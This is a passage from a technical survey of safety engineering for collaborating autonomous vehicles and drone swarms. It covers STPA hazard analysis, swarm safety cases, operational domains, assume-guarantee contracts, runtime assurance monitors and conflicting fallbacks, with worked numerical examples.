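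Telling the model why its proposal was rejected can help. If the software reports that B is too close to stop, the model can suggest that A wait instead. *AeroWeaver* (2026) describes an earlier system, RoCo, in which robots revise their negotiated plans after feedback from a motion planner. But the next proposal is not guaranteed to be better, and each attempt takes time.

Another option is to let the model decide alone when negotiation fails. In *Proxifield* (2026), agents reply to a proposal with an acceptance, a rejection or a counter-proposal. If any reply is missing or negative, the sender's language model chooses the sender's final action. This avoids a stalemate, but on a road it would bring back the risk of two cars entering the same junction at once.

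A fixed default rule is safer. If the robots in *GameChat* cannot agree after four messages each, they assign the roles by a rule that needs no conversation. Cars could fall back on ordinary traffic priorities, and a surveillance team could keep its current division of the area until all its members accept a new one. Engineers would then have to prove safety and progress only for the default rule and the checking software, and negotiation could only improve on the default. But the default must still work when circumstances change. If a drone has crashed, keeping the current division leaves its area unwatched until the others agree on a new one.

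## Hazard analysis and safety cases for collaborating vehicles

A team of vehicles can follow a correct protocol and still be unsafe. The proofs about the perimeter drones do not cover collisions, and an auction can assign every drone the right area even if their routes cross. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for everything else that could go wrong. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the team is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

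### Looking for unsafe actions

Many hazard analyses start from a broken part, such as a failed motor, and trace the consequences. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* explains that these can happen when working components interact unsafely. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, for example, both aircraft's TCAS computers were working.

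STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The analysis has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. Look for situations in which each control action would be unsafe.
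4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For step 3, *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways a controller may create a hazard: by taking an action, by not taking it, by taking it too early, too late or out of order, and by continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of a program that proposes plans for a fleet of drones to a human operator. The operator might approve a plan too late for it to serve the mission, for example because the program updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing the next version. The problem then lies in how the two interact, since neither has failed. Limiting how often the program may change its plan would probably help.

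In this arrangement, the program makes the plan but the operator is responsible for the result. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, call this an authority–responsibility mismatch and point out that the responsible party must also monitor the one with authority. They also note that US airworthiness rules still assume that an aircraft is its pilot's tool.

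### Actions that are harmless alone

Kopeikin and Leveson extended STPA to teams because the standard method gives little guidance on controllers that work together. They first classify an interaction along seven dimensions:

- whether the controllers are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises the other or they are peers
- whether they cooperate, compete or have mixed motives
- whether their links reach the whole team, only neighbours or nobody
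- whether they send messages, watch each other or just predict each other
- whether their roles are fixed in advance, change during the mission or are improvised
- whether engineers designed them together or they first meet in the field

Drones from rival delivery services are harder to analyse than two drones from one factory because their goals may only partly align and they may never have interacted before.

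The framework then defines nine collaborative dynamics, which are things a team does that a lone controller does not. The table illustrates them with drones that share a surveillance job.

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Two drones agree who takes the next shift |
| Mutually closing control loops | One drone steers by what another's camera detects |
| Cognitive alignment | Both drones have the same record of who is on watch |
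| Shared authority | Either drone may close the same airspace |
| Transfer of authority | One drone hands its area to another |
| Dynamic authority | A drone may give orders only during an emergency |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A new leader takes over |
| Dynamic membership | A drone leaves to recharge |
| Dynamic connectivity | A ridge cuts a radio link |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics than systems already in use, though the researchers caution that the sample is not representative.

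The main addition to the method is a search for unsafe combinations of control actions. Suppose drones A and B take turns watching a gate and share one charging pad. Each has two possible actions, watching and charging. Two controllers that can each take or not take two actions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A drone can't watch and charge at once, so nine remain here:

| | B watches | B charges | B does neither |
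|---|---|---|---|
| A watches | Both are at the gate and may collide | Safe | Safe |
| A charges | Safe | Nobody watches, and both need the pad | Nobody watches |
| A does neither | Safe | Nobody watches | Nobody watches |

Charging is a perfectly good action for either drone. It becomes unsafe only when the other drone is not watching the gate.

The order of the controllers' actions matters too. For two controllers with two actions each, the method lists eight timing cases, in which one controller starts or ends an action before the other starts or ends a different one. If drone A starts charging before drone B starts watching, the gate is unwatched in between. If B arrives before A leaves, both drones are at the gate. A handover therefore almost always involves a gap or an overlap, and the engineers have to choose between them. They could require an overlap, with the arriving drone at a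 different height.

The analysts next use the nine dynamics to explain how each unsafe combination could arise. Both drones might charge at once because a lost message left them with different records (cognitive alignment), or because both still list a third drone as on watch after it has left the team (dynamic membership). They derive a requirement from each explanation, for example that A may not leave until it has detected B at the gate.

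An analyst using standard STPA could also find the case in which both drones charge, but only if they thought to ask what B was doing at the time. The extension requires them to ask, but it produces a long list of combinations. Ten drones with two actions each have 2²⁰, or about a million. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) therefore uses an algorithm that works with more abstract descriptions and automates part of the search.

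Kopeikin tried the complete method, STPA-Teaming, on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one system, the method's developer did the analysis, and any second analysis of a design may find something new. A fairer test would give the same unfamiliar design to two groups of analysts, each using one of the methods. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies STPA-Teaming to aircraft that communicate by laser and so must keep pointing at each other. The analysis found flaws in coordination as well as failures of individual components. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to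 a certification programme in operator training.

### A safety case for a swarm

A list of hazards is only the start of a safety case. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a six-stage process for building the rest of the argument for a swarm, whose overall behaviour emerges from the interactions of its members. They adapted the process from guidance on machine learning and illustrate it with robots that store and fetch jackets in small boxes in a cloakroom at public events. Engineers can return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

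1. **Scope.** The engineers describe the cloakroom, the robots' sensors and short-range radio, and what the swarm should achieve. They identify hazards for the swarm as a whole, such as robots blocking an important path, and trace how one robot's failure could spread to its neighbours.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits. On a day without faults, for example, the swarm must have less than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second. A robot within 3 metres of an attendee must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second.
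3. **Data.** They decide what to measure and under what conditions. Simulations must include slopes and radio failures, and a robot may use data only from robots within 5 metres. A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
4. **Behaviour.** They design rules for the individual robots, by hand or with an optimisation algorithm, and test whether the swarm does its job. To meet the collision limit, they might reduce the top speed or add a camera.
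5. **Verification.** They pick a method for each requirement. Simulation or physical tests suit a broken wheel, because its motion is hard to model formally. A probabilistic model is better for calculating how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** They record how real use may differ from the tests, then try the swarm in realistic conditions with a way to shut all of it down.

Each stage produces one part of the argument, and together the parts form the safety case.

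The cloakroom requirements also show that waiting is not always safe. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site, meaning that they have not moved for more than ten seconds. A hovering drone usually only wastes battery, but robots all giving way to one another could block a fire exit, so deadlock, normally a liveness failure, is also a safety hazard here.

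Some of the limits need more work. In a swarm of ten, allowing "fewer than 10%" of the robots to be stationary means that none may ever be stationary. Another requirement allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the normal rate were one collision every two days, the engineers would have to detect one extra collision in 2,000 days.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements, and checked all but one of them in a simulated copy of a laboratory 4 metres square. This is a much smaller scale than the largest event they have in mind, which has 10,000 guests. They leave a worked example of the whole process to future work, so the cloakroom illustrates the method but is not yet a finished safety case. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and criticises earlier work for building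 formal models of swarms without data from simulations.

### Leaving the expected setting

A safety case covers a stated setting, but a gust of wind can carry a drone out of it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York method by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), calls this setting the operational domain and requires separate arguments that the system is safe inside it and that it remains safe outside.

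The argument about operation outside the domain must establish that the system can recognise the boundary, cross it safely in either direction, and follow a minimum risk strategy while outside. In one of York's examples, severe weather blows a drone out to sea and cuts its contact with the base. Landing, the usual emergency response, may be wrong there.

Sensors can't detect the boundary perfectly, so the system should use a stricter one. If a drone may fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, it might treat 12 as the limit. When the wind hovers around 12, the drone could switch between treating itself as inside and outside the boundary every few seconds, so it may be better for it to treat itself as outside for a minimum time.

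Handing control to a person is another option, but it is slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels 525 metres in that time.

SACE covers a single system that may meet others, but does not explicitly address the extra problems of systems that collaborate. When one drone leaves, conditions can change for the rest of the team. If wind forces A to return home from the gate while B is charging, B is still within its own domain, but its plan no longer works. For a team, the operational domain should probably include the number of teammates still working and the state of the links between them.

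### Checking vehicles one at a time

Verifying a whole team at once quickly becomes impractical as the team grows, and parameterised model checking helps only when the vehicles are alike. Assume-guarantee reasoning, also called compositional reasoning, gives each vehicle a contract, which states what the vehicle guarantees if its surroundings meet an assumption. Engineers verify each vehicle against its own contract, then check that every assumption follows from another vehicle's guarantee.

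Suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The front car guarantees that it never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 20² / (2 × 6) = 33 metres to stop. The rear car reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops within 10 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres, at least 3 metres behind the front car. The rear car's manufacturer needs to know only the front car's maximum braking rate, not how its software works. If the front car breaks its guarantee and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres and the rear car hits it, even though the rear car has met its own contract.

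This reasoning is sound because the front car's guarantee does not depend on the rear car. Trouble starts when each vehicle relies on the other. Suppose two drones survey the same field, A below 50 metres and B above:

- A stays below 50 metres as long as B stays above.
- B stays above 50 metres as long as A stays below.

Two drones may collide even if each passes verification and keeps to its contract. If both cross the 50-metre line at the same instant, the assumption behind each contract no longer holds.

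The contracts work if they refer to time. Suppose each drone guarantees to stay in its band for the next second, provided that the other was in its own band up to the start of that second. If both start in their bands, both stay there for the first second, which meets the condition for the next second, and so on by induction.

Adding time in this way does not fix a circular guarantee about liveness. Suppose drone A guarantees to land eventually if drone B does, and B guarantees to land eventually if A does. Both can keep flying until their batteries are empty without breaking their contracts, because "eventually" sets no time limit. At least one drone must guarantee to land whatever the other does, or by a deadline.

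Circular reasoning may be hard to spot in a real safety case, since one manufacturer's documents might cite another's guarantee, which depends on the first manufacturer's product. Drawing an arrow from each guarantee to the assumptions behind it would show any loops. The arrows will usually end at an unproved assumption. Casimiro and colleagues, for example, assume that a properly granted crossing is safe. The vehicle should check such assumptions while it operates, where possible.

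### Switching to a fallback

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a planner they cannot verify. A monitor watches the planner and hands control to a verified fallback when necessary. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the fallback and the condition for switching between them.

The switching condition is easy to get wrong because it must account for how far the drone can travel before the monitor's next check. Suppose a drone is flying at 12 metres per second towards a fence it must not cross, and its fallback is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop. The monitor checks the position every half second, and at one check the drone is 20 metres from the fence. Braking would still work at that point, but if the planner stays in control and holds the same speed, the drone will be 14 metres from the fence at the next check, which is too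 close to stop in time.

But the planner might accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. By the next check, the drone has flown 6.5 metres and is travelling at 14 metres per second. It now needs 24.5 metres to stop but has only 13.5. The monitor should therefore switch to the fallback at 6.5 + 24.5 = 31 metres, plus a margin for errors in position and delays in braking. At each check, it must confirm that the fallback will still be safe at the next one, whatever the planner does in between. The same invariant keeps Cai and colleagues' cars able to brake.

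If the condition for switching to the fallback is too cautious, the fallback keeps interrupting the mission. Returning control to the planner needs a wider margin than switching to the fallback, or the drone may alternate between the two.

A monitor is also a controller, so engineers can apply STPA to it. The monitor might switch when the planner's action was safer, fail to switch, switch too late, or return control too soon. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a proposed flight test that combines a controller trained by reinforcement learning with safeguards against collisions and against leaving the permitted area.

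### Fallbacks that conflict

A fallback that is safe for one drone may not be safe for a team. Suppose drone A is surveying at 40 metres and drone B is directly above it at 60 metres when both lose their radio link. A's fallback is to climb to 80 metres and fly home. B's is to hover for a minute in case the link returns. Each fallback worked when engineers tested it in empty airspace, but when both drones follow theirs at the same time, A climbs into B.

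Drones are especially likely to use their fallbacks at the same time, because jamming or a sudden storm affects all of them. In July 2023, a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne suffered a technical fault, and as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River. Landing is a sensible response for one faulty drone over a field, but these drones did it together over a river, and almost 350 were lost in the water. Nobody was hurt.

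If either a planner or a fallback can control each of ten drones, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before considering when each drone switches. If the drones follow fixed routes and do not react to one another, engineers can check them in pairs, because every collision involves at least two drones. There are 45 pairs, and each has four combinations of planner and fallback, which gives 180 checks. Each check must allow for a switch at any moment. The routes also have to be chosen together, for example by giving each drone its own column of air to climb in and its own height for the flight home.

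Checking vehicles in pairs misses limits that the whole group shares. For example, if a landing site has room for five drones, any two can land there, but ten cannot. Pairwise checks also cover only collisions, so they don't detect that an area is left completely unwatched when every drone in a surveillance team returns home safely. Operators therefore need another way to watch the area or a rule that keeps some drones in place for as long as that is safe.

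### A proposal for whole fleets

The Melbourne incident is the main example in *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The paper proposes extending runtime assurance from single drones to fleets and protecting it against cyberattacks. Decisions are divided among three levels. Each drone monitors itself and can act alone. At the second level, a more capable "fog drone" combines reports from nearby drones, or the drones reach a consensus among themselves. A ground station oversees the whole mission and can overrule the other two levels.

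The system rates each problem from SIL-A to SIL-D. A small error in one drone's sensor calibration is SIL-A, a brief loss of contact with one drone is SIL-B, and GPS jamming that affects part of the swarm is SIL-C. An attack on the swarm's entire control system is SIL-D, and the drone that detects it reports it directly to the ground station.

Each drone needs a fallback that is compatible with the others' without any messages, because lost communication is one of the most common reasons to need a fallback. A level above the individual drones could resolve conflicting fallbacks, for instance by having drone B move before drone A climbs, but this depends on communication, as does waiting for a consensus. In a SIL-D attack, the link to the ground station may be jammed or controlled by the attacker.

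TII describes the overseeing system as simpler and more predictable than the one it oversees, yet the design uses machine learning to detect anomalies on each drone. If engineers cannot verify the detector, they cannot show that the drone will switch to its fallback in time. A fixed rule such as the 31-metre limit should probably set the latest point for switching, with the learned detector allowed only to trigger the fallback earlier. An early switch could still send a drone into its neighbour, so engineers would also need to check the drones' fallback paths together. TII reports that it has implemented monitoring on individual drones and is still exploring how to scale the approach to fleets.
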